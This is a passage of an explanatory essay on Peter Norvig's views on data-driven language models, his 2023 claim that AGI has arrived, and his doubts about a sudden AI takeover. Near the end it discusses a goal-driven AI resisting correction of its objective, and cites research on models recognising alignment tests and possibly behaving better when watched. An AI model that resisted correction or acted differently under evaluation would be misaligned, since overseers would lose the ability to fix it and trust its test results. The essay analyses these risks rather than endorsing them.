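# Peter Norvig on Artificial General Intelligence and AI Risk

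## Norvig's career and trust in data over theory

Peter Norvig is an American computer scientist, a former director of research at Google and the co-author, with Stuart Russell, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. In 2023 he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, though people disagree about how wide the range has to be and how well the system has to perform. By contrast, engineers build or train narrow AI for one task or a fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess. Norvig doubts that AGI will bring a sudden takeover, but he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He took these positions late in a career that began with the question of how much a machine can learn about language from data, without a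 theory of language to guide it.

### Career

Norvig's high school had a computer and a programming class, which was unusual in 1974. It also had a linguistics class, and he told McGovern and Eaton (2016), in *An Interview with Peter Norvig*, that the combination got him interested in models of language. He started graduate work in AI in 1980, on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), and received a PhD from Berkeley in 1986, according to Stanford HAI's official biography, *Peter Norvig*. In 1998 he took over a division of about 200 people at NASA's Ames Research Center. At Google he managed the core search team from 2002 to 2006 and later directed the research group.

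The textbook first came out in 1995 and is now in its fourth edition. According to his home page, *Peter Norvig*, more than 1,500 universities use it. In 2011 he and Sebastian Thrun taught an online introduction to AI that enrolled 160,000 students and helped start the wave of free online university courses. He is now a fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

Norvig did not start out as a believer in data. For about 14 years he tried to get language models to work with logical rules, and then he switched to probability. A language model, in the modern sense, assigns probabilities to the next word given the words before it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed such models in 1948. The simplest ones, called n-gram models, look back only a word or two and get their probabilities by counting:

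P(third word | first two words) = count(all three in sequence) / count(first two in sequence)

If a body of text contains "the big" a thousand times and "the big game" twenty times, the model gives "game" a probability of 2% after "the big". With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10^15 such probabilities. Nobody can write that many by hand, so they have to come from a large amount of text.

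### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all researchers at Google, published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The title is adapted from the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had wondered why short equations explain so much of physics. They argued that language is different, since even an informal and incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They concluded that researchers should stop acting as if they were going to find an elegant theory, and use the data they have.

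The data they had in mind included a corpus that Google released in 2006, with frequency counts for sequences of up to five words in a trillion words of web text. It was poor by the standards of linguistics. The older Brown Corpus held a million words with hand-corrected grammatical tags, while the web text had no tags and plenty of misspellings and broken sentences. But the Google corpus was a million times larger, and the authors thought its size outweighed its faults.

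They argue that simple models with more data beat elaborate models with less, roughly because much of language consists of events that are individually rare but common taken together. English speakers call an important football match a "big game" and not a "large game", and no general rule about adjectives yields that. An elaborate model with little text has to summarise it, and the summary omits such cases, whereas a simple model with enough text can just store them. Machine translation had already moved in this direction. Early systems relied on elaborate rules of syntax and meaning, but the systems of 2009 consisted mostly of large tables of memorised phrases, with general rules only where these worked better than memorisation, as with dates and numbers.

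The authors also suspected that many tasks need a threshold amount of data before a method works well. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the hole with pixels from other photographs. The results were poor with thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

In the comments on The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a blog post about the paper, one reader objected that millions of photographs exist of the Eiffel Tower but only a few of most other places, so the method would fail nearly everywhere. Norvig replied that the program needed no photographs of the particular street because it generalised from other streets. The reader added that different sciences often discover the same idea and give it different names, and that statistics about words will not connect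 the two literatures if they share no vocabulary. Norvig agreed that the field could not yet make such connections.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) advised against abstract representations, such as clusters of related words that a program finds for itself, because they are hard to learn and check and tend to lose information. It held that words and word combinations were enough for many tasks. Present-day language models instead turn words into long lists of numbers, which are adjusted during training. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers even when the wording differs. In Biewald's November 2020 podcast interview, *Peter Norvig, Google’s Director of Research*, Norvig said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is really about inventing representations. The 2009 paper was right to favor huge amounts of unlabelled text, but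 wrong about the kind of model that would benefit most from it.

Norvig never went as far as some of his admirers, though. An article in *Wired* had credited him with the view that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called this "a silly statement" and denied having made it. Even a table of word counts is a model, though an inelegant one.

Eight years after the paper, another group at Google tested the idea on images. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, noticed that vision models had kept growing since 2012 while the largest standard training set had stayed at about a million images. They trained a network on 300 million images instead. A program had assigned the labels from web signals, and about 20% of them were noisy. The authors then adapted the network to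 other tasks, such as locating objects in photographs. On a standard test of that skill the score rose from 34.3 with the usual million images to 36.7 with the 300 million, and to 37.4 with both. They also trained on samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images to see the shape of the curve, which turned out to be logarithmic:

score ≈ a + b · log(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size requires ten times as many images as the one before.

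This supports the 2009 paper's claims about data volume and noise, but it is evidence against the paper's claim about simple models. A 50-layer network gained 1.87 points from the larger dataset, while a 152-layer network gained 3. An earlier study with 100 million images found that performance levelled off, but Sun and colleagues suspect that its models were too small to benefit.

By 2020 Norvig was adding qualifications. When Biewald asked whether he would take anything back, Norvig was not sure that he would, but said that the paper promoted one point of view, important at the time, and that "data isn't everything" needed saying as well. Google had found places where data was a liability, perhaps as well as an asset. Recordings of private conversations, for example, improve speech recognition but do harm if they leak. Google's response was federated learning, which trains the model on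 the user's own device and shares the model's parameters but not the recordings. As Biewald remarked, the data is still useful in that case, but Norvig had changed his estimate of the risk of holding it.

### The dispute with Noam Chomsky

The linguist Noam Chomsky had rejected statistical models of language since the 1950s. In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday, he said that people who work on them have a notion of success that is new in the history of science, namely approximating unanalysed data. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, reduced the complaint to five points and answered each of them:

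1. Engineering success is irrelevant to science. Norvig agrees that it is not the sole goal or measure of science, but he takes it as evidence, short of proof, that a model has got something right.
2. Modelling linguistic facts accurately is butterfly collecting, and the underlying principles are what matter. Norvig replies that science needs facts as well as theories, and that the laborious gathering of facts takes up most of its history.
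3. Statistical models are incomprehensible and provide no insight. Norvig grants that nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time. One can still learn from where the model fails and from how it improves with more data.
4. The models simulate language in the wrong way, since speakers go from a meaning to a sentence structure to words and never consult a table of probabilities. Norvig concedes that a table keyed on the previous words cannot capture all of language, and says the same of grammatical trees without probabilities. He adds that listeners receive a noisy signal and have to work out what the speaker most likely meant, which is a problem in probability.
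5. A proof shows that statistical models cannot learn language, so language must be innate. The proof is a theorem that E. M. Gold published in 1967: for certain large families of formal languages, no strategy guarantees that a learner will identify the right one from example sentences. Norvig thinks that children face a different task. In any case J. J. Horning showed in 1969 that probabilistic grammars of the relevant kind are learnable to within an arbitrarily small error. Norvig accepts that humans have some innate capacity for language, but says that we don't know how it works.

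By 2011, trained probabilistic models already dominated in engineering. Norvig reported that all the major search engines and speech recognisers used them, and that a statistical system was clearly the best for every one of some 4,000 language pairs in machine translation except Japanese–English.

The most concrete part of the dispute is about two strings of words that Chomsky made famous in 1957:

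(a) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(b) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Pereira (2000) quotes Chomsky's argument about two strings of words: (a) "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and (b) "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Chomsky argued that neither string, nor any part of it, is likely ever to have occurred in English, so a statistical model must rule out both for the same reason, even though only (a) is grammatical.

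The argument works only if a model gives zero probability to anything absent from its training data. A model that only counts does this, so it gives both strings a probability of zero. One standard fix is smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one to every count, so that an unseen pair of words gets a small probability. Another is to have the model group words into categories. The phrase "green ideas" may never appear in the training data, but words like "green" often appear before words like "ideas", and far less often after them. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step. String (a) has four steps from one word to the next, so if it is on average ten times as probable at each step, it is 10,000 times as probable overall as the other string.

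Norvig reports that Pereira trained a model with categories on newspaper text, and that it made (a) 200,000 times more probable than (b). Because Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, Norvig repeated the experiment on books from 1800 to 1954, using a much cruder model with smoothing and no categories. It still made (a) about 10,000 times more probable.

This refutes the 1957 argument as Chomsky stated it, but it does not make probability the same thing as grammaticality. Norvig notes that such models also rate both strings as far less likely than "Effective green products sell well", and he counts this in their favour. A defender of Chomsky can object that two perfectly grammatical sentences get very different probabilities, so probability mixes grammar with meaning and word frequency and cannot by itself show whether a sentence is grammatical. Norvig replies that grammaticality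 itself comes in degrees. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but somebody wrote "It quaked her bowels".

Chomsky's best objection, that prediction is not explanation, still holds. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* records the comparison Chomsky used at MIT. Scientists could build a statistical simulation of a bee's dance when it returns to the hive, without trying to understand why the bee dances. However accurate the simulation, they would not know that the bee is telling other bees where to find food.

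Norvig's own examples lend this some support. Counts from a trillion words show that the spelling rule "i before e except after c" is less accurate than plain "i before e". The exception lowers accuracy from 79.3% to 75.3%, because of words like "science" and "species". But Norvig admits that a bigger and far more accurate table of letter sequences would offer little insight, and that insight would require a model that accounts for sounds and the language each word came from. He also gives three ways to find the number of handshakes among the justices of the US Supreme Court, using two formulas and a table that runs from zero to nine justices. All three agree for up to nine justices, but the table would not cover a tenth if Congress added one.

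Norvig's comparison of Chomsky to the television host Bill O'Reilly is less convincing. O'Reilly declared that nobody can explain the tides, and Norvig argues that both men want a deeper "why" than science provides. But Laplace explained the tides by deriving them from the gravity of the sun and moon, which is the kind of explanatory principle Chomsky asks for. A purely statistical account would be a table of tides compiled from harbour records.

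Prediction without explanation also has a practical drawback, which Norvig described to Biewald in 2020. Researchers had examined a program that distinguished huskies from wolves and found that snow in the picture was one of its most important clues. Such a program does well on photographs like those it was trained on but makes mistakes when someone takes a pet dog outside in winter.

### Surprise at scaling

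Norvig's preference for data did not help him foresee how quickly AI would progress. In May 2011, he wrote in a Hacker News comment that he could not see how a system that successfully learns language could be anything other than statistical. He agreed with his critics that such a system was "a long ways away".

Norvig had tried neural networks, the technique behind today's language models, and given them up. Around 1981 Geoffrey Hinton came to Berkeley to talk about them, and Norvig and some fellow students built one from scratch. It learned exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. When they gave it a real problem, it ran overnight and for another day without reaching an answer, and the students went back to hand-built knowledge. Norvig told Biewald that with modern computing power it would probably have finished in five seconds. He was also surprised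 that training a system on one language task, such as answering questions, helps it with another, such as summarising.

In November 2025, on the *AGI Is Here* episode of the podcast Digital Disruption, Norvig called the progress of the last few years "certainly unanticipated by me". He had not expected more data and processing power, together with a few clever algorithms, to make such a difference. When he was a graduate student, the linguistic part of the problem, syntax and the definitions of words, seemed manageable to him. He thought the hard part would be what goes on in the head, such as how a person reacts to a sentence or relates it to another one, and he assumed that somebody would first have to work out how thinking works. Instead, engineers took something close to a blank slate, with the ability to pay attention and learn, and trained it on billions of words.

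Norvig thinks nobody really anticipated that this would work. That is too strong, since some laboratories were spending heavily on larger models before 2022 because they expected size to improve results. Norvig himself favoured data but did not predict this outcome. In 2009 he and his co-authors hoped more data would help computers interpret web pages and match up the tables on them, but they did not mention a program that could hold a conversation.

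## The claim that general AI has already arrived

The new chatbots had surprised Norvig, and he soon called them AGI. On 10 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the magazine *Noema* published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig. They held that the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that these models had many flaws, such as inventing scholarly citations and court cases, repeating biases from their training data and making simple arithmetic mistakes. But in their view, fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate project.

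### The argument from generality

The essay bases its argument on a comparison with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC could run instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them depending on a condition, so it had a wider range of uses than earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Today's computers are much faster and more reliable, but no more general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predict that people will one day see the models of 2023 in the same way, as the first examples of AGI, though poor ones.

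Earlier AI systems were narrow. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and did nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. Neural networks later took on harder problems, such as recognising images, but engineers still chose the task and labelled the data for it. According to the essay, frontier models are general in five ways:

1. Topics. Their training text covers anything that people have written about online.
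2. Tasks. The same model can summarise, translate, answer questions, tell stories, do customer support and call on other software.
3. Modalities. The most popular models handle images as well as text, and some systems process audio and video or control robots.
4. Languages. They converse in dozens of languages, and translate even between pairs for which the training data has no example translations.
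5. Instructability. They can learn a new task from the prompt.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth, which researchers call in-context learning. In "few-shot" learning, the user gives the model several examples of a task and then a new case. In "zero-shot" learning, the user only describes the task. The essay's example is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "north" and "south". No engineer collected training examples of equiantonyms, because the category did not exist. The authors still call a network trained on twenty tasks narrow, because it is confined to the tasks its designers thought of, whereas in-context learning lets users give a model any task they can describe.

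They say that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions, not a single yes or no. But they also write that frontier models "can perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, provided that people can pose and answer it in natural language and measure the performance. This conflicts with their own list of flaws, which includes simple mistakes in arithmetic, a task that meets all of those conditions.

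### Four reasons for reluctance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offer four explanations for why most commentators would not call these systems AGI: they are sceptical of the tests, are committed to rival theories of AI, believe that humans or living things are special, or worry about the economic consequences.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig share much of the scepticism about using tests to measure AI. A person who passes a law exam probably knows a good deal of law beyond the questions asked, but developers may have tuned a model to that type of question, so its pass is weaker evidence of wider knowledge. People also tend to assume that anyone who writes fluently is intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the simple-minded gardener in *Being There* whom everyone takes for a sage.

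The rival theories are mostly symbolic, meaning that they describe thinking as manipulating symbols by logical rules. Such a system infers that a red chair is not blue, but a chair can be both, and words like "chair" have no exact boundary, so systems built this way broke easily. Some defenders of the approach, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, maintain that AGI will need some kind of symbolic machinery. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply by distinguishing two kinds of criticism. A prescriptive critic says that a system must both pass the test and work in a certain way. They reject this because they think the test should be enough, and if it isn't, somebody should improve it. An empirical critic says that a certain method will not succeed. That can be useful advice, but it is refuted if a system using that method passes a well-constructed test.

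The distinction is a good one, but it depends heavily on the tests being "well-constructed". A critic can accept that only performance matters and still doubt that the existing tests measure it. The authors have just raised that doubt themselves about law exams.

In response to human exceptionalism, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas want to separate intelligence from consciousness. Nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine. Asking the model is unreliable because its answer depends on how its developers tuned it, and both ChatGPT and Bard were trained to deny being conscious. A better account of consciousness would not change any system's measured competence at any task, so they think consciousness doesn't belong in a definition of AGI. Several of their critics agree.

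The economic explanation is more speculative. The authors imagine AGI arriving in 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College to plan the new field. Most Americans were then optimistic about technology, and its gains were spreading widely. In 2023 the gains were going to the rich, and the authors read some denials that AGI exists as a reaction to that economic threat. They ask readers to discuss directly who benefits and who suffers from AGI, without denying its existence. This is sensible advice, but critics' motives don't affect whether they are right.

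### Critics on the word and on the abilities

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis answered within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus had earlier defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. The models of 2023 failed on reliability, since they could not dependably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or work out family relationships, although their training data presumably explained all of these. Marcus and Davis also asked how anyone could know that the most important parts of AGI were in place before seeing a finished AGI. They expected AGI to require at least a few more paradigm shifts.

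Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that graphics chips, made for video games, turned out to be good for training neural networks, and nobody calls the chips AGI. But a programmer has to write new software for each new use of a chip, whereas a language model can work from the user's description. They also say that if language models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything. But people are generally intelligent and still use calculators, so a general intelligence need not be the best tool for every task.

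Marcus reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, also thought the essay had lowered the standard for AGI. Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A few weeks later, he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system for grading AI in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). *Levels of AGI* agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI should be defined by what a system can do and not by how it does it, that it does not require consciousness or a body, and that the ability to learn new tasks is essential. It disagrees with them about performance, arguing that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct has generality but does not yet perform well enough.

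They therefore rate performance and generality separately. A system is either narrow or general, and its level depends on how well it does on most of the tasks in its range:

| Level | Performance required | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
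| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English competes with that of fluent English speakers. For a set of tasks T and a performance level p, the idea comes to this:

G(p) = (number of tasks in T on which the system reaches level p) / (number of tasks in T)

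A general system reaches level p when G(p) covers most of T. Disagreements over which tasks belong in T and how high p should be are about the meaning of "AGI", whereas disagreements over the value of G(p) are about the system's abilities.

On this reading, Legg and Norvig may hardly disagree about what the models could do. Morris and colleagues place the *Noema* definition at "Emerging AGI" and Legg's at "Competent AGI", so the two men could accept the same test results and still use different labels. Norvig and Marcus disagree partly about the definition, because they differ on whether AGI has to be as reliable as a person. They also disagree about whether a 2023 chatbot could competently do "pretty much any" information task, which is a factual question, and Marcus was right that it could not.

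The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the essay in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (DAIR Institute, 2023), and described its claim as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a paper they wrote with three colleagues and included in the episode's reading list, argues that no fixed set of test questions can measure general ability. This objection applies to the DeepMind levels as much as to the essay, because any real test has to replace T with a sample that somebody chose.

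Another objection to the levels is that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, attributes this objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. This is closer to the scorecard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked for, but it also blurs the sharp break between narrow and general AI that their argument depends on.

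### Whether the comparison with ENIAC holds

A computer's generality can be proved. Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Another machine is equally general if it can imitate every such rule, because it can then carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Strictly, this requires unlimited memory, which no real machine has. Norvig used this standard in his Digital Disruption interview of 17 November 2025. He said that a machine that can run statements in sequence, branch on a condition, and read and write memory is "as general as a Turing machine", and that nothing can be more general.

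Nobody has a proof of this kind for the competence of a language model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite two mathematical results. Neural networks stacked in the right way can perform the same calculations as any computer program, and a network can learn to approximate any computable function, to any desired accuracy, from examples of its inputs and outputs. Both results counter the claim that neural networks are incapable of intelligence in principle. But they concern networks that somebody could build and train, and they were equally true when neural networks could only label photographs, so they cannot show that a particular model crossed a threshold in 2022 or 2023.

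Evidence of what a particular language model can do comes one task at a time. Success on a thousand tasks is a good reason to expect success on the next similar one, but doesn't guarantee it. Given a correct program, ENIAC would produce the right answer unless a part broke or it ran out of time or memory, whereas a language model can get a task wrong even when the description is perfectly clear. Separating what a system can do from how well it does it is therefore possible for a computer but much harder for a language model, since saying that a model "can multiply" means little without saying how often its answers are right. On this point, Morris and colleagues have the stronger argument.

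The comparison with ENIAC holds on one point, that a single system can take on new work through instructions, without anyone rebuilding it. Language models go further than ENIAC in one respect, because they don't need an exact program. Norvig explained the difference to Digital Disruption with the example of accountants. In the 1980s people predicted that spreadsheets would eliminate 90% of them, but adding up columns was a small part of the job. The larger part was knowing which expense goes in which column. All earlier tools required somebody to formalise the problem first. Norvig thinks current AI is the first tool that can help people get from a messy half-understanding to something that works.

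### Norvig's own tests

Norvig has tried some of this himself. *pytudes* (Norvig, 2015) is his GitHub collection of short Python programs and notebooks, which he compares to the études that musicians practise. Several recent ones test language models.

In one 2024 notebook, Norvig asks whether language models have enough theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, to solve the Cheryl's Birthday puzzle. Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday: May 15, 16 and 19, June 17 and 18, July 14 and 16, and August 14, 15 and 17. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, but he knows Bernard doesn't know either. Bernard says he didn't know at first but now does. Albert says he now knows too.

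Only the 18th and 19th occur once, so Bernard would know the date if he had heard either. Albert is sure he doesn't, so Albert's month cannot be May or June. Bernard can work this out too, which leaves him five dates. He can pick one only if his day is not the 14th, which July and August share. That leaves July 16, August 15 and August 17. Albert could not choose between two dates in August, so the answer is July 16.

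The puzzle went viral in 2015, so a model could have memorised the answer. Norvig therefore asked for a program that solves it. Most of the chatbots he tried in 2024 recalled the answer, July 16, but none wrote a working program, because they mixed up what each character knew at each point. He concluded that they had no theory of mind, at least on this problem. In another 2024 notebook, *The Languages of English, Math, and Programming*, he found that models did better at writing a program to solve a puzzle than at solving it directly.

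These results are now out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models coped consistently better with changes in the wording and details of such tasks, though the paper attributes the gains to more robust problem-solving. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran part of a 2023 test on newer models, using conversations in which people come and go and each knows different things. The newer models did substantially better but still fell short of human performance.

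Norvig's next large comparison went much better for the models. Advent of Code is an annual contest that sets a series of programming puzzles in December. In 2025 Norvig solved the 12 puzzles himself and gave them to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT as well. Business Process Incubator's *2025 LLMs in Review by Peter Norvig* reproduces his conclusions:

- The models produced code that gave the correct answer to every puzzle.
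- The three were roughly equal in quality.
- They knew the things one would want an experienced software engineer to know.
- A year earlier, no model could perform anywhere near this level.

Norvig added that he was starting to think he should use a language model for all his coding.

However, the models' code had about five times as many lines as Norvig's, according to Greenspun (2025) in *AI will write such verbose code...*, a blog post on the comparison. One commenter thought this unfair, because Norvig used his own library of helper functions without counting its lines, and because the models would have written shorter code if he had asked. The objection concerns the code's length, not whether its answers were correct. A programmer who blogs as jackpal (2025) independently found much the same. At the start of 2025 he had to write his own software to let a model work on the puzzles. By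 the end of the year, several off-the-shelf agents solved all of them after a simple prompt explaining the rules, one of them in 13 minutes.

Advent of Code is a favourable test for language models because each puzzle has a complete description and a single checkable answer. It fits the conditions in the 2023 essay almost exactly. By December 2025, the word "competently" had become accurate for at least this type of task.

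### The restatement of November 2025

A month before that contest, Norvig restated the claim in milder terms. He told Digital Disruption that he doesn't really like the term AGI because everybody means something different by it, and the difficulty of achieving it varies by "five, six, seven orders of magnitude" depending on the definition. But he stood by the essay if one takes the "general" in AGI seriously. He said that around 2022 the field went from writing programs for specific purposes to writing programs that can do things their inventors never thought of.

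But he does not expect a moment when people say that AGI is here. If phones with access to all the world's information had replaced trips to the library in a single day, people would have called it an incredible transformation. The change was gradual, and people got used to it. He thinks a present-day chatbot would have convinced everybody in 1990 that AGI had arrived. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people would react, and the essay had warned that fluent text makes people overestimate the intelligence behind it.

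Norvig now prefers to ask how to make the systems better, more reliable and safer. That brings him closer to his critics, who had focused on reliability in 2023. He also said that he and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, largely agree on what is missing, including certain kinds of reasoning and a better connection to the physical world. LeCun wants to abandon the current approach and start again, while Norvig wants to keep improving it. Norvig singled out reflection as one improvement. Early chatbots produced one word after another without pausing to think, which he compared to an "artificial politician". Newer systems can try ten approaches, then criticise and compare them before responding.

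### The 2023 flaws in late 2026

Arithmetic has improved the most. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 asked 67 models to do seven multiplications five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, so Marcus's example of five-digit multiplication no longer counts against the best models. It still counts against some others, such as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, also a newer model, which scored 10 out of 35.

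In November 2025 Norvig was impressed that the mathematician Terence Tao had compared an AI system to a "not incompetent" graduate student. A year later AI systems had solved well-known open problems, and proof-checking software had confirmed the proofs. One of the five tasks Marcus proposed in 2022 as a test for AGI was to convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form, and AI can now do it. Another was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but that requires a body, and Morris and colleagues would not demand it of an AGI.

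The other flaws on the list, invented references and biases from the training data, are less frequent or less obvious than in 2023 but have not gone away. Measurement also remains a problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind levels, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. "Emerging" is too low a grade for what the best models now do in programming and mathematics, but nobody has properly tested whether they outperform half of all skilled adults on most other cognitive tasks.

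## Why Norvig doubts a sudden AI takeover

Norvig thinks general AI is already here, but he does not expect a sudden loss of human control to follow. The scenario he rejects goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call the fastest version a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days or months, too fast for anyone else to respond. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether general AI could improve itself that quickly, and they were still arguing about it in 2011. Norvig has given four reasons for doubting a hard takeoff, in an essay from 2015 and in interviews from 2020 and 2025.

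### Intelligence as a "monolithic superpower"

In *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, Norvig complained that Good's argument "fetishizes 'intelligence' as a monolithic superpower". The smartest person is not always the most successful, and governments do not always adopt the wisest policies. Norvig had recently spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution. He then imagined what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, which thinks as well as any human but a thousand times faster, and was pretty sure it would have failed too. An hour of its thinking would equal about six weeks of his, and people have already spent far longer on the problem.

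Norvig also appealed to computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices needs 2^n steps. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Norvig wrote that for some problems, nobody will ever have enough computing power, however clever they are.

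In 2025 Norvig added an example from when Google was considering buying ITA, an airline travel company. A former colleague who worked at ITA told him that Google's programmers could copy 90% of its software right away. The rest dealt with the many odd time zones, fees and national regulations that nobody had written down and that ITA had found one at a time. Norvig told Digital Disruption that an AI agent might one day discover such exceptions by acting in the world, but that this was still "a generation away". If an agent has to learn them from experience, thinking faster would not help much.

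But a machine does not have to solve every problem to outmatch people. Mathematicians proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect chess on an n-by-n board grows exponentially with n, so chess is the sort of problem Norvig had in mind. Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because it only had to play better than he did. A system that was much better than people at writing software, persuading and making money could gain a great deal of power even if it could not resolve conflict in the Middle East.

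Good's argument also requires less than Norvig suggests, because the machine only has to be very good at designing AI, not at everything. Designing AI involves many rare surprises too, but researchers find many of them by running experiments on computers, which AI agents can also do. So the complexity argument shows that intelligence has limits, but not that those limits are near the human level.

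### Faults that all complex systems share

Norvig also argues that the faults people fear in AI are common to complex systems. He agreed in 2015 that nobody knows how to build large AI systems safely and reliably, but said the same of large systems without AI. The internal combustion engine has served people well for 150 years, but has also brought pollution, political instability over oil and a million deaths a year.

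One worry concerns programs that maximise expected utility. Such a program estimates the state of the world, considers the actions open to it, simulates their possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest score:

score(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) · U(outcome)

U measures how desirable each outcome is. If people specify the wrong U, the program will pursue the wrong thing even if its predictions are accurate. Norvig replied that people make this mistake without AI. The US Constitution specifies what its framers wanted, and it permitted slavery. Over 600,000 people died in the effort to correct that error with the 13th Amendment. He made a similar argument about autonomy. Traffic lights replaced police officers and make some errors that an officer would not, but people have decided that the trade is worthwhile.

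The traffic light comparison is limited because a traffic light does nothing to stop an engineer from fixing it. A system that plans towards an objective may have a reason to interfere, since it would no longer pursue that objective after the correction. The Constitution is a closer parallel but not a reassuring one, because slaveholders fought a war to prevent the correction. They resisted because they benefited from the error, whereas with AI the resistance could come from the faulty system itself.

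Norvig's later writing weakens the comparison. The 2015 essay concluded that computers are tools. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that a screwdriver's purpose clearly belongs to its maker or user, but that a general AI system is harder to classify as a mere tool because its skills go beyond what its programmers imagined and it can write prompts for itself.

Recent evidence about safety testing also fits the comparison poorly. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what models can do. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a honeypot, a deliberate temptation to misbehave. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, but engineers wrote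 that software on purpose, whereas language models can recognise tests without being programmed to do so. If models behave better when they recognise a test, developers could miss the faults that Norvig expects careful design to remove.

### Gradual progress and straight lines

Norvig's best-known argument is that change will be gradual and people will get used to it, as they did with smartphones. In 2020 he told Biewald that people will have robots that can hold real conversations and do things for them, and will regard these robots as just another thing they own.

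Norvig also said that "singularity is in the eye of the beholder", referring to a point at which AI improves so fast that the world changes beyond recognition. He said the futurist Ray Kurzweil sees all the curves as exponential and the present as a special time. But Norvig said of the same curve on log paper, "It was a straight line yesterday and it'll be a straight line tomorrow." Each step up log paper multiplies a quantity by the same amount, so an exponential curve becomes a straight line.

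This is correct for a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. A hard takeoff is different, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Norvig himself described it to Digital Disruption as a model that doubles in a week, then in a day, then in an hour. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

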